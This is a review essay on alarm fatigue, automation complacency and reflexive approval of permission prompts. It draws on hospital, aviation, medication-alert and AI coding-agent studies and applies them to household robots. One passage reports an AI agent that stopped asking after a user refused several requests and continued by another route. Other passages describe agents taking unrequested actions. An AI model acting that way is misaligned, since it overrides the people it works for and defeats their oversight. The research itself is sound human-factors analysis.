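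In an adult-ward study by Voepel-Lewis, summarised in the 2016 review, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. But response time was not associated with exposure to *false* alarms, so workload may explain the difference better than lost attention or distrust.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher could follow nurses from a patient with many alarms to one with few. A nurse whose attention has been dulled by repetition should respond slowly to both patients, while a nurse who is sorting alarms should be slow only with the first. A stricter test could use a simulator, where nurses hear either five or eighty harmless alarms before a real emergency sets off an ordinary-looking one. The researcher would have to keep the workload and every clue about the patient's condition the same,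 and tell both groups how likely an alarm is to be real. A slower response after eighty alarms would then point to dulled attention.

The studies so far don't settle it, though I'd say "mostly triage" is the better reading of the larger Philadelphia study.

 

Either way, triage only protects patients when the dangerous alarm looks different from the others. A lethal heart rhythm has its own alarm, but an emergency can also begin with an ordinary low-oxygen alarm. A nurse who sorts alarms sensibly will be slow to reach that one, as would a nurse whose attention has dulled. One nurse manager told Liu and colleagues that she sometimes gives alarms less attention because harm from them seems rare.

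### What happened when hospitals cut alarms

In 2013, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in serious alarm-related incidents. In its 2014 safety goal, NPSG.06.01.01, the Commission told hospitals to make alarm safety a priority and to have policies for managing alarms by 2016. Liu and colleagues note that the goal was still on the Commission's list in 2025.

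Hospitals can reduce alarms. The 2016 review found eight studies of practical changes. In one, daily electrode changes were associated with 46% fewer alarms per bed. On a children's ward, alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day when staff adopted a set of changes that included replacing electrodes daily and taking children off monitors promptly. The staff reported no missed emergencies, but did not publish a statistical test of the drop in alarms.

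The effect on patients is less clear. In a randomised trial from 1997, Rheineck-Leyssius lowered the oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 85% for patients recovering from surgery. Alarms fell by 61%, but the incidence of truly low oxygen lasting more than a minute was 6%, compared with 2% under the 90% limit. Staff presumably stepped in later because the alarm came later. A simulated 15-second delay cut alarms by a similar amount, but sudden, severe drops were also detected later.

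Another hospital reported that rescue events fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges and that transfers to intensive care fell by about half. But it had also started monitoring every patient on the ward, so the improvement may have come from the extra monitoring rather than from the alarm delays and wider limits.

The main results that the review tabulates for these eight studies don't include response times, so they can't show whether nurses answered the remaining alarms any faster. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) comes closer, with a simulator experiment that randomly assigned 30 nurses and nursing assistants to one of two settings. The default setting produced 18 alarms, and the modified setting left out seven that needed no action. Participants addressed 68.9% of the alarms at the default setting and 86.7%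 at the modified one, where they also made fewer errors and reported a slightly lower workload.

The two percentages have different denominators, so the increase doesn't show whether people addressed more of the actionable alarms. On average, people addressed about 12 of 18 alarms at the default setting and between nine and ten of 11 at the modified setting. Eight alarms were actionable in both settings, and people could already have been addressing all eight at the default setting.

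Fewer alarms may not be enough. In a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit, a team switched off ten kinds of alert, added a 10-second delay to oxygen alarms and turned down the volume of yellow alarms. These steps did not do enough to improve alarm fatigue, according to *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue*. Sowan and colleagues report that nurses there complained that the monitors were hard to navigate. When Sowan's team tested 30 nurses on a simulated patient, 27 could adjust the more familiar blood pressure limits, but only half could change the lower limit for average blood pressure.

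Patient-specific limits work only if somebody sets them. In the gynaecological unit, the limit differed from the preset value in 35 of 1,873 alarms about a patient's condition, or 1.9%.

Klopfenstein and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unknown whether cutting non-actionable alarms reduces alarm fatigue or improves responses. Researchers had only recently validated a questionnaire for measuring alarm fatigue, and nobody had yet used it to test an intervention.

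### From the ward to the kitchen

The distinction between false and non-actionable alarms applies well to robots' questions. When a robot asks whether it may throw out half a lemon, its uncertainty may be justified, but the question is of little use as a warning, just like an accurate heart-rate alarm that requires no action.

Nurses' response times don't carry over to the owners of household robots. An owner has none of a nurse's training, pay or backup from colleagues, which is a reason to expect worse responses from her. But a fire would damage her own kitchen, and she has far fewer signals to deal with. Five questions a day at half a minute each would take two and a half minutes, so they can't overload her the way 33 alarms an hour overload a nurse.

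The owner in the battery example was also outside the range of exposure these studies measured. She had about forty questions in a week, while the lowest group in the 2015 study had up to 29 non-actionable alarms in two hours. Whether the hospital findings apply to her depends partly on which explanation for ignored alarms is right. If the number of signals dulls attention, a few questions a day may do little harm. If people respond mainly to the odds that a signal matters, an owner can still learn to ignore a robot that asks rarely, because she has little reason to get up when only one question in 112 matters.

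She also has less information to help her sort the robot's questions. The text messages Philadelphia nurses received for alarms gave only the room number and the word "monitor", but the nurses knew the patients and could look at the bedside screen. The owner on her sofa may have only the grey box.

An unanswered question also differs from an unanswered alarm. A monitor reports something that is already happening to a patient, so delay can be dangerous. A robot that asks before it acts usually does no harm while it waits. But many alarms stop by themselves when the patient recovers, so a nurse who waits often doesn't need to act. The robot's question stays on the owner's phone with the chore half done, and the quickest way to clear it is to press yes.

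## Complacency and distrust: laboratory studies of automated aids

The hospital studies left open whether frequent alarms dull nurses' attention or nurses sensibly ignore alarms that are probably false. In a laboratory, researchers can give two groups the same work and change only how often a machine is wrong. Such experiments have found two opposite errors, and the same machine can cause both. People stop acting on warnings after many false ones, and they stop checking the machine when it is silent if it has worked well for a long time.

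Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish *compliance*, the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, from *reliance*, the tendency to refrain from acting when there is no alert. A driver who brakes when the parking sensor beeps is complying with it, and a driver who keeps reversing because it hasn't beeped is relying on it.

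With a household robot, compliance means treating a question as a possible sign of danger, and reliance means not checking on the robot while it works without asking. Suppose the robot is putting away a battery in a foil packet. If the owner complies too little, she approves storing it above the oven without looking at the packet. If she relies too much, the robot may put it there without asking and nobody will notice.

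A perfectly rational owner would base her compliance on precision, the share of safety questions that flag a real danger, which was one in 112 in the example household. She would base her reliance on how often the robot's silence is safe. Over 20 days, that robot takes about 1,899 actions without asking, and on average 0.1 of them are dangerous, or one in 19,000. A robot with a hit rate of 30% instead of 90% would miss seven times as many dangers, so about one in 2,700 of its unasked actions would be dangerous. That is still only about one dangerous action a month, often without consequences. An owner would struggle to tell the two robots apart from experience, and she has good reason to relax with either.

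### Complacency and competing tasks

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the founding experiments. Forty people used a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target on course by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed.

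The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some people it stayed constant, either high or low. For others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine had changing reliability.

The constant condition included automation that was steadily poor, so steady performance, and not just good performance, seems to make people careless. A machine that visibly gets worse from time to time gives people a reason to look at it again.

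When Parasuraman and colleagues made monitoring the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's pattern of reliability made no difference. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) builds on this finding and links complacency to situations where manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. On this account, complacency is more a way of dividing limited attention than a character flaw, since people with several tasks take attention away from the one a machine is already doing.

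This is bad news for household robots, because people buy them so they can do something else. The reassuring result applies to someone who sits and watches the robot, and an owner who did that would gain little from having it. The simulation also put everything on one screen, whereas the robot may be working in another room. But an owner isn't flying an aircraft, and she may have attention to spare if she is only half watching television.

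### How people respond to false alarms

The *cry-wolf effect* is a weaker or slower response to real warnings after false ones. By the early 1970s, psychologists were studying how a false alarm changes people's fear of a second, similar threat, and later experiments examined people's behavior.

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) studied how the precision of a warning affects how quickly people respond. People responded more slowly when warnings were often false. The researchers also pointed out that even very sensitive detectors often have low precision, as the robot in the example household does.

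For his dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) tested 138 students with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports that about 90% of people matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be real. If three alarms in four were real, they answered about three in four. The other 10% or so answered either all alarms or none.

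Matching may feel like a fair compromise, but it's a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike. Suppose a share p of the alarms is real and a person answers the same share at random. She is right when she answers a real alarm, which happens with probability p × p, or ignores a false one, which happens with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). So:

share of correct decisions = p² + (1 − p)²

| Alarms that are real | Correct decisions when matching | Correct decisions with the better fixed rule | Real alarms ignored when matching |
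| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% (answer all) | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% (either rule) | 50% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 75% (answer none) | 75% |

Matching never does better than the better of the two fixed rules. The table also gives both errors equal weight. If ignoring a real alarm could lead to a fire and answering a false one takes half a minute, answering every alarm may be best even when few are real.

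The example robot asks about 90% of dangerous actions. If its owner examines only one safety question in 112 (0.9%) and approves the rest without looking, together they catch about 0.8% of the dangers. With the better detector, one question in 12 concerned a danger, and if she examined questions at that rate, they would catch about 7%. A robot with an excellent hit rate can therefore help catch very few dangers if its questions look alike. These figures extrapolate far beyond Bliss's result, since his lowest rate was 25%, and a real owner would pick out the questions that sounded worrying.

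The minority who went to extremes also matter, because the same robot could be fairly safe with an owner who reads every question but not with one who reads none.

### Do false alarms do more harm than misses?

A designer can usually reduce false alarms only by accepting more misses. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the two errors directly with 32 students, who did two tasks at once:

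1. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place.
2. They watched a gauge and pressed a key if its value left a safe range, which changed every 30 seconds. The gauge was hard to read on purpose, and checking it took mental arithmetic.

Each student did 80 scored trials, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. One group worked without help. A second had a perfect aid, a synthesised voice that announced every failure. A third had an aid that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The last group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty aids were right on 60% of trials. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

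| Group | Agreed with a real alarm | Agreed with a false alarm | Average time to report a failure after a real alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect aid | 96% | no false alarms | 0.41 s |
| Aid with false alarms | 93% | 35% | 1.69 s |
| Aid with misses | 100% | no false alarms | 0.37 s |
| No aid | no alarms | no alarms | 0.91 s (no alarm to respond to) |

Students whose aid gave false alarms still agreed with 93% of its real alarms, but took about four times as long as students with a perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid. Students whose aid missed most failures answered its few alarms immediately, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed, since they knew they had to keep looking.

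False alarms also affected reliance, which is more surprising. The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so the students could have safely ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Their joystick tracking was worse anyway, even before the first alarm. The average tracking error was 243 in this group and 182 in the group with misses, while the groups with a perfect aid or no aid averaged between 98 and 131.

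Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses. They suggest that false alarms interrupt more often and are easier to notice, so people may come to see the whole system as unreliable without separating its two kinds of error. Their data support this conclusion for the gauge, but the difference in tracking error between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, an experiment on alerts about nearby air traffic, student pilots also complied less as false alerts became more common, but they did better on their other task, as would happen if they had started ignoring the alerts.

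The two results suggest different outcomes for the owner who gets forty questions a week. She might lose all trust in the robot and watch it, which would partly make up for her careless answers. Or she might approve its requests without thinking and go back to her film. The second seems more likely at home because, unlike the students, she gets no bonus for catching failures, and she has no gauge in front of her.

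The experiment is a poor guide to where a designer should set the threshold. Half of its trials contained a failure, whereas the example household has one dangerous decision in 2,000. Both kinds of error also had about the same consequence for the students, a screen that flashed red, but at home the consequences differ.

When danger is rare, an aid's overall reliability is a poor guide to whether people will take its warnings seriously. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* puts the point below which an automated aid may be worse than none at about 70–75% reliability. The 60% aid with false alarms fits that rule of thumb, but the rule is misleading for the example robot. That robot chooses correctly between asking and acting in about 95% of its decisions, well above the threshold, even though nearly all its safety questions are needless.

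### Looking without seeing

An owner who looks at each question may still miss the danger. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people become much less accurate when the thing they are searching for rarely appears. Their observers looked for a tool among overlapping, see-through photographs that roughly imitated an X-ray of a suitcase. When the share of pictures containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, observers missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

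One question in 112 is about 0.9%, so a dangerous question is about as rare for the robot's owner as the rarest targets were for Wolfe's observers. She might open the photo of the packet on the shelf, glance at it and see nothing wrong, because nothing was wrong in any earlier photo. Unlike someone showing the cry-wolf effect, she has responded to the question and believes she has checked.

The effect also occurs outside laboratory studies of students. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment in which experts missed 30% of cancers when the images came up during normal clinical work, where cancer is rare. They missed only 12% of the same cancers when the researchers showed them in a set with many cancers. Since the cancers were the same, harder images can't explain the gap. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings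 for airport screeners, and for drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

The rarity of each particular danger also matters. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An owner may see a question about something hot every few weeks, but one about a swollen battery only once in ten years. Unlisted hazards are likely to be rare, like the swollen battery.

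Fleck and Mitroff (2007) raise a serious objection to this research in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. They argue that many of these misses are slips of the hand, so rarity doesn't necessarily stop people from seeing the target. People get used to answering "nothing there", their answers speed up, and they press the key just before they register the target. When participants were allowed to correct their last answer, they caught their mistakes.

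Slips probably explain part of the effect, but it has been hard to remove by other means. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, which included making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. If haste were the whole problem, slower answers should have helped. The only method that helped was showing bursts of pictures with frequent targets and telling people whether they had been right, and it also led to more false alarms. The expert mammographers' 30% is also hard to attribute to slips.

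Owners get little feedback at home. If an owner approves a dangerous action and no harm follows, she learns that a quick glance was good enough. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pools the research on how feedback changes a searcher's *criterion*, the amount of evidence a person wants before saying that a target is there. An owner who has approved a hundred harmless photos may want a great deal of evidence before she says no.

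Letting her correct an answer would help with pure slips, such as pressing yes and realising a second later what the packet was, but only if the robot hasn't already put the packet down.

### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers at work. Their software raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the effect in radar records of 497 such alerts at five US centres. They determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took, and whether the two aircraft ended up closer than the rules allow.

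Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at the centres with the highest false-alert rates did not ignore more of the true alerts or answer them later, as would be expected if false alerts bred distrust. These centres also had no more cases of aircraft getting too close than the others. Wickens had co-written the student experiment that found a strong cry-wolf effect, so he is unlikely to have set out to disprove it.

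This result deserves a lot of weight because it comes from trained people doing their real jobs, with lives at stake. It isn't conclusive, though, because it compares only five centres, with about 263 true alerts between them (53% of 497). The centres also differ in traffic and staff, and a correlation across them could miss a modest effect.

A bigger problem in applying these results to a household robot is that more than half of the alerts were true. Other air traffic studies have found much lower rates. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimate that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route centres were nuisances. They based this partly on how often controllers responded, so a real alert that a controller ignored might count as a nuisance. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic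 controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system as false. That leaves about one true alert in 158, much closer to the robot's one in 112 than to the rate Wickens and colleagues studied.

One likely reason the controllers in the 2009 study kept responding is that they didn't depend on the alert. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before it sounded, because they were already watching the aircraft on radar. When an alert did sound, they could judge it at a glance. Dixon's students could check too, but checking meant doing arithmetic while the joystick target drifted away.

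Being able to check an alarm quickly may not fully protect against the effects of false alarms. In an earlier experiment that Dixon and colleagues describe, pilots flew a simulated drone and watched gauges whose green and red zones took almost no effort to read. More false alarms still appeared to lower both compliance and reliance, although the measurements were too imprecise to be sure about reliance.

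Another possible reason is that many false conflict alerts are understandable. Two aircraft may really be converging, and the alert is false only because one of them was about to turn. A controller who sees this can conclude that the software monitors the right thing and is just set cautiously. The students' aid gave alarms while the needle was inside its range, so they had no such reason to excuse its errors. None of these studies directly compared the two kinds of false alarm, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

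If this is right, some needless questions from a robot reduce trust more than others. Suppose the robot asks whether it may put a candle on the shelf above the oven, and the oven turns out to be cold. The owner says yes and can see why it asked. She would see no such reason for a question about half a lemon, and probably far more of her forty questions that week were like the one about the lemon than the one about the candle.

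## Approval without reading: evidence from prompts and warnings

People often ignore alarms, but when a robot's question holds up a chore, they tend to say yes without paying attention. Because that yes starts the action, it can cause an accident, whereas a nurse who ignores an alarm delays the response to an emergency that has already begun.

### Why yes is the easy answer

An owner who refuses a robot's request often has to answer another question, which saying yes would have avoided. If the owner tells the robot not to put the battery above the oven, the robot is still holding it and has to ask where else to put it. Software developers have the same problem with AI agents, programs that use a language model to edit files and run commands on a person's behalf. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such agents and then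 surveyed 115. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and found another way to continue. Another interviewee said that asking defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

The robot has also already proposed the shelf, and the owner needs a reason to refuse but not to agree. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), describes two known biases that also make agreement more likely. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they agree with it more readily if they see it before forming their own view. The person giving permission usually also wants the job done, so she is poorly placed to judge whether it is safe.

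Experience also encourages owners to say yes quickly, since their earlier quick approvals did no harm. Reading each question takes a few seconds, and an owner may go for years without seeing any benefit from it.

### From careful reading to habit

The practitioners' accounts suggest a path that the owner of a new robot might follow:

1. She reads every question in full because she doesn't know what the robot might suggest.
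2. She starts to recognise the questions and checks only one detail. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they skim permission requests, 31.8% that they check the name of the file, and 25.2% that they look at the command or title.
3. The box itself becomes the cue to press yes. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and stopped caring.
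4. She approves by default, as 20.6% of respondents said they do.

Of the respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno's team suspect the true share is higher. But 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and one interviewee had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. The team asked people to recall their behavior rather than following them over time, so the order of the steps is an inference.

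*Habituation* is the decline of attention to a signal that is repeated without consequence, and it was one explanation for nurses' slow responses. Researchers can't tell from clicks alone whether people have habituated or are sensibly choosing which signals to ignore, so some have measured brain activity and eye movements. Salerno and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Vance, Jenkins and others, which combined brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments, as evidence that repeated exposure to security warnings can reduce attention to them.

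Appearance seems to matter too. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recount older research in which people accepted consent dialogs by rule of thumb if they resembled familiar boilerplate. If the owner's habit of approving is tied to the look of the grey box, a question about a battery triggers it as easily as one about a lemon.

### One dangerous command among the ordinary ones

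Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the most direct measurement of reflexive approval. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, needs the user's approval before it runs commands. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the commands and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

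The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. The automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most for unlisted hazards. A person in the loop is supposed to catch what the machine can't recognise, but testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the checker let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). The commands that the checker missed may have been less obviously dangerous. Even so, the testers added very little: the checker alone stopped 937 commands, and the checker and testers together stopped 943.

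Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. The drop fits habituation well. But testers were already approving about 83% of dangerous commands near the start, so habit formed during the session can't account for most of the failures. They may have brought the habit from other software, failed to understand the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage.

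That last possibility is a real weakness of the experiment. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and a developer might look harder at a command that would delete a year of her work. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It doesn't say whether it chose the position of the swapped prompt at random, or how many testers were in the late group. If fast clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts before the swap, part of the fall from 17% to 5% would be due to differences between the testers rather than the effect of repeated prompts.

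Anthropic found some evidence of the same pattern in real user sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and the two groups of sessions may have involved different users and work.

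Willison (2026), a programmer outside the company, readily believed that asking people to click OK every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. He also noted that the checker still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the announcement's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the same announcement. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. The company takes the higher figure as a sign that many users click reflexively. That may well be true, but the approval rate can't show it, because most of the commands are safe and should be approved anyway.

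Suppose a robot asks 2,000 questions, one of which concerns a real danger. Four imaginary owners answer them:

| Owner | Approval rate | Chance of stopping the danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads everything, refuses only the dangerous action | 99.95% | 100% |
| Reads nothing, approves everything | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses 60 questions at random | 97% | 3% |
| Refuses the dangerous action and 59 others she dislikes | 97% | 100% |

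The best and worst owners' approval rates differ by only 0.05 percentage points, and the two owners with identical rates are very different from each other, so a manufacturer that tracked only this rate would learn almost nothing about safety.

Anthropic's comparison with another kind of request is a better argument. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no. But people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger.

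Researchers can separate good approvals from careless ones in two ways. They can plant a dangerous request, as Anthropic did, or have experts review real decisions and judge each one. Hospitals have used expert review for years.

### Doctors who click past medication warnings

When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software may compare it with the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function, and show an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a menu. The alert is about a drug the doctor has already chosen, whereas a robot asks about an action that its owner may not have thought about at all. But in both cases the person can dismiss the interruption with one click.

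Doctors override most of these alerts. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Pharmacists, doctors or other reviewers checked overrides against patients' records and clinical guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue or inattention, since an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision.

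*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers three years of alerts about drugs and kidney function. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of the alerts, and reviewers judged only 85 of the 289 overrides they examined to be appropriate. The 40 prescribers who had received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the others averaged 70%.

That may be habituation, but prescribers who get many alerts probably also have different patients. In the same study, the 25 people who overrode the most alerts did so only slightly less appropriately than the rest. If repetition had made them stop reading, the gap would probably be bigger.

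Other research links repetition with overriding. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which clinicians' acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, a study of painkiller warnings for patients with particular genes, also reports more overriding with each additional alert. However, it offers the sensible explanation that many of the alerts concerned a drug the patient had already taken without trouble. Doctors were more likely to heed an alert when the last prescription was long ago.

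"Patients have tolerated before" is also one of the two most common reasons Poly and colleagues found for overriding alerts. For a doctor it can be good evidence, because it concerns the same patient and the same drug. The robot's owner has similar evidence about lemons. She can infer from her forty harmless answers that the robot's questions are usually needless, but she has never seen it put a swollen battery on a warm shelf.

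Some overrides are dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the 62 primary care providers who overrode most often. Reviewers judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage. In two Saudi hospitals, staff overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, and *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that drug allergy warnings were among those they most often overrode wrongly. No reason was recorded for 37.7% of the overrides, so we can't tell whether the doctor had weighed the risk or just clicked.

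### When people do say no

People do not click through every warning. Providers in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* accepted 40% of the 24,849 drug-interaction alerts they received. The practices had filtered out many clinically unimportant alerts, which may be why the share is so high. Hossain and colleagues cite a large 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt, which found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depends strongly on their design.

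*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the most relevant counterexample for a household because none of its 113 participants worked in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Seven went beyond anything the user had asked for. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

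They also made sensible distinctions between actions. About 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which is harmless and arguably helpful, but only about 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

Hossain's team ran a harder test, in which 80 volunteers reviewed requests from an AI agent. Half the requests were unsafe, often because of earlier steps. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a harmlessly named file that it had built from the raw invoices. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with a display that spelled out the combined consequence of the steps. However, they took about twice as long to decide with that display and refused slightly more harmless requests.

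| Experiment | Who answered | Unsafe or unrequested actions | Share of those approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1,053 professional testers | 1 per session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |

One likely reason for the gap between the first row and the other two is how rarely there was something worth refusing. Yan's and Hossain's participants met such a request every few questions, so reading was worthwhile. The experiments also differ in many other ways. For example, Yan described each action in plain language, and her sessions were short, at about 11 minutes on average. A household robot's users and wording would resemble those in Yan's study, but its requests would seldom have anything wrong with them, as in Anthropic's.

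Hossain's result shows that some bad approvals have little to do with habit. Participants made only twelve decisions, hardly enough to tire them, yet they approved more than half of the unsafe requests when the prompt left out what they needed to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found the same problem in 31 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In those cases, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader could have approved many of them.

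Asking fewer questions may not be enough, because two of Yan's groups saw fewer prompts than the first group and were no more careful. The second group answered only ten prompts because a model had already allowed eight of the necessary actions. Seven of the ten concerned an unrequested action, and the group approved 46.1% of those, slightly more than the people who answered all 18. The third group wrote standing rules first, chose "ask me" for most of them, and saw about 11 prompts each. They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that came up. Yan can't say why, and the third group's own rules determined which prompts they saw. Eleven minutes may also be too short for people to notice that most of the prompts matter.

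### What changes when a robot asks

A robot's owner can often check what she is being asked about more easily than a developer can. A command such as "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script will do, so the developer has to open the script and read the code. The owner can see that a battery is swollen. If she is in the kitchen, she can look at the packet, feel that the oven is warm, and give a good answer within seconds, without any technical knowledge.

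She loses most of that advantage on the sofa. The question "Put this packet on the shelf above the oven?" describes a movement but not its effect, much like a command shown without its consequences. A photo may help, but it won't show that the shelf is warm. To find that out she would have to get up, which is much harder than pressing yes.

The owner gets far fewer questions. Anthropic says that developers may face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day, and the testers who did worst had already answered at least 50 in one session, more than she answers in a week. Her attention may recover between questions, as theirs couldn't, but the experiment covers single sessions and so offers no evidence on this.

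Mistakes are also harder to undo in a kitchen. Developers interviewed by Salerno and colleagues considered whether they could reverse an action, and one relied on backups and version control, which keeps earlier copies of files. With that protection, quickly approving an ordinary edit can be reasonable. Some household actions are just as easy to undo, since the owner can take half a lemon back out of the bin if it is still clean, but she can't undo a fire or a broken pitcher.

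The battery falls somewhere in between. For a while after the robot puts it on the shelf, anyone could take it down without harm. But the owner has pressed yes and gone back to her film, and the robot has moved on to the next item on the worktop, so nobody has a reason to check on it.

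## Switching the questions off

An owner who is tired of pressing yes can turn the questions off in the settings. She will probably do it when she is annoyed, and they stay off until somebody changes the setting back. During that time she loses the chance to stop any danger the robot would have asked about, not just the one she might miss by ignoring or carelessly approving a single question.

In the example household, the robot asks five safety questions a day, or about 1,825 a year, and about 16 of those concern a real danger. If an owner who would have caught half of the 16 switches the questions off, about eight more dangerous actions go through each year. Switching them off makes no difference if the owner approves everything anyway, so it does the most harm in homes where somebody was still reading the questions. But few people approve everything. Even after 50 prompts, Anthropic's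 testers refused about 5% of the dangerous commands, and with the questions off they could not have refused any.

### Smoke alarms and cooking

Smoke alarms are a good parallel because they warn untrained people in their own homes, and researchers have followed them for months or years. Most use either an ionisation sensor, which responds quickly to the fine particles from open flames, or a photoelectric sensor, which responds better to slow, smouldering fires. Cooking also produces fine particles, so ionisation alarms go off more often when there is no fire. Fire researchers call these false alerts *nuisance alarms*. Researchers can study how the extra nuisance alarms affect people's behaviour by putting one kind of alarm in some homes and the other kind in similar homes.

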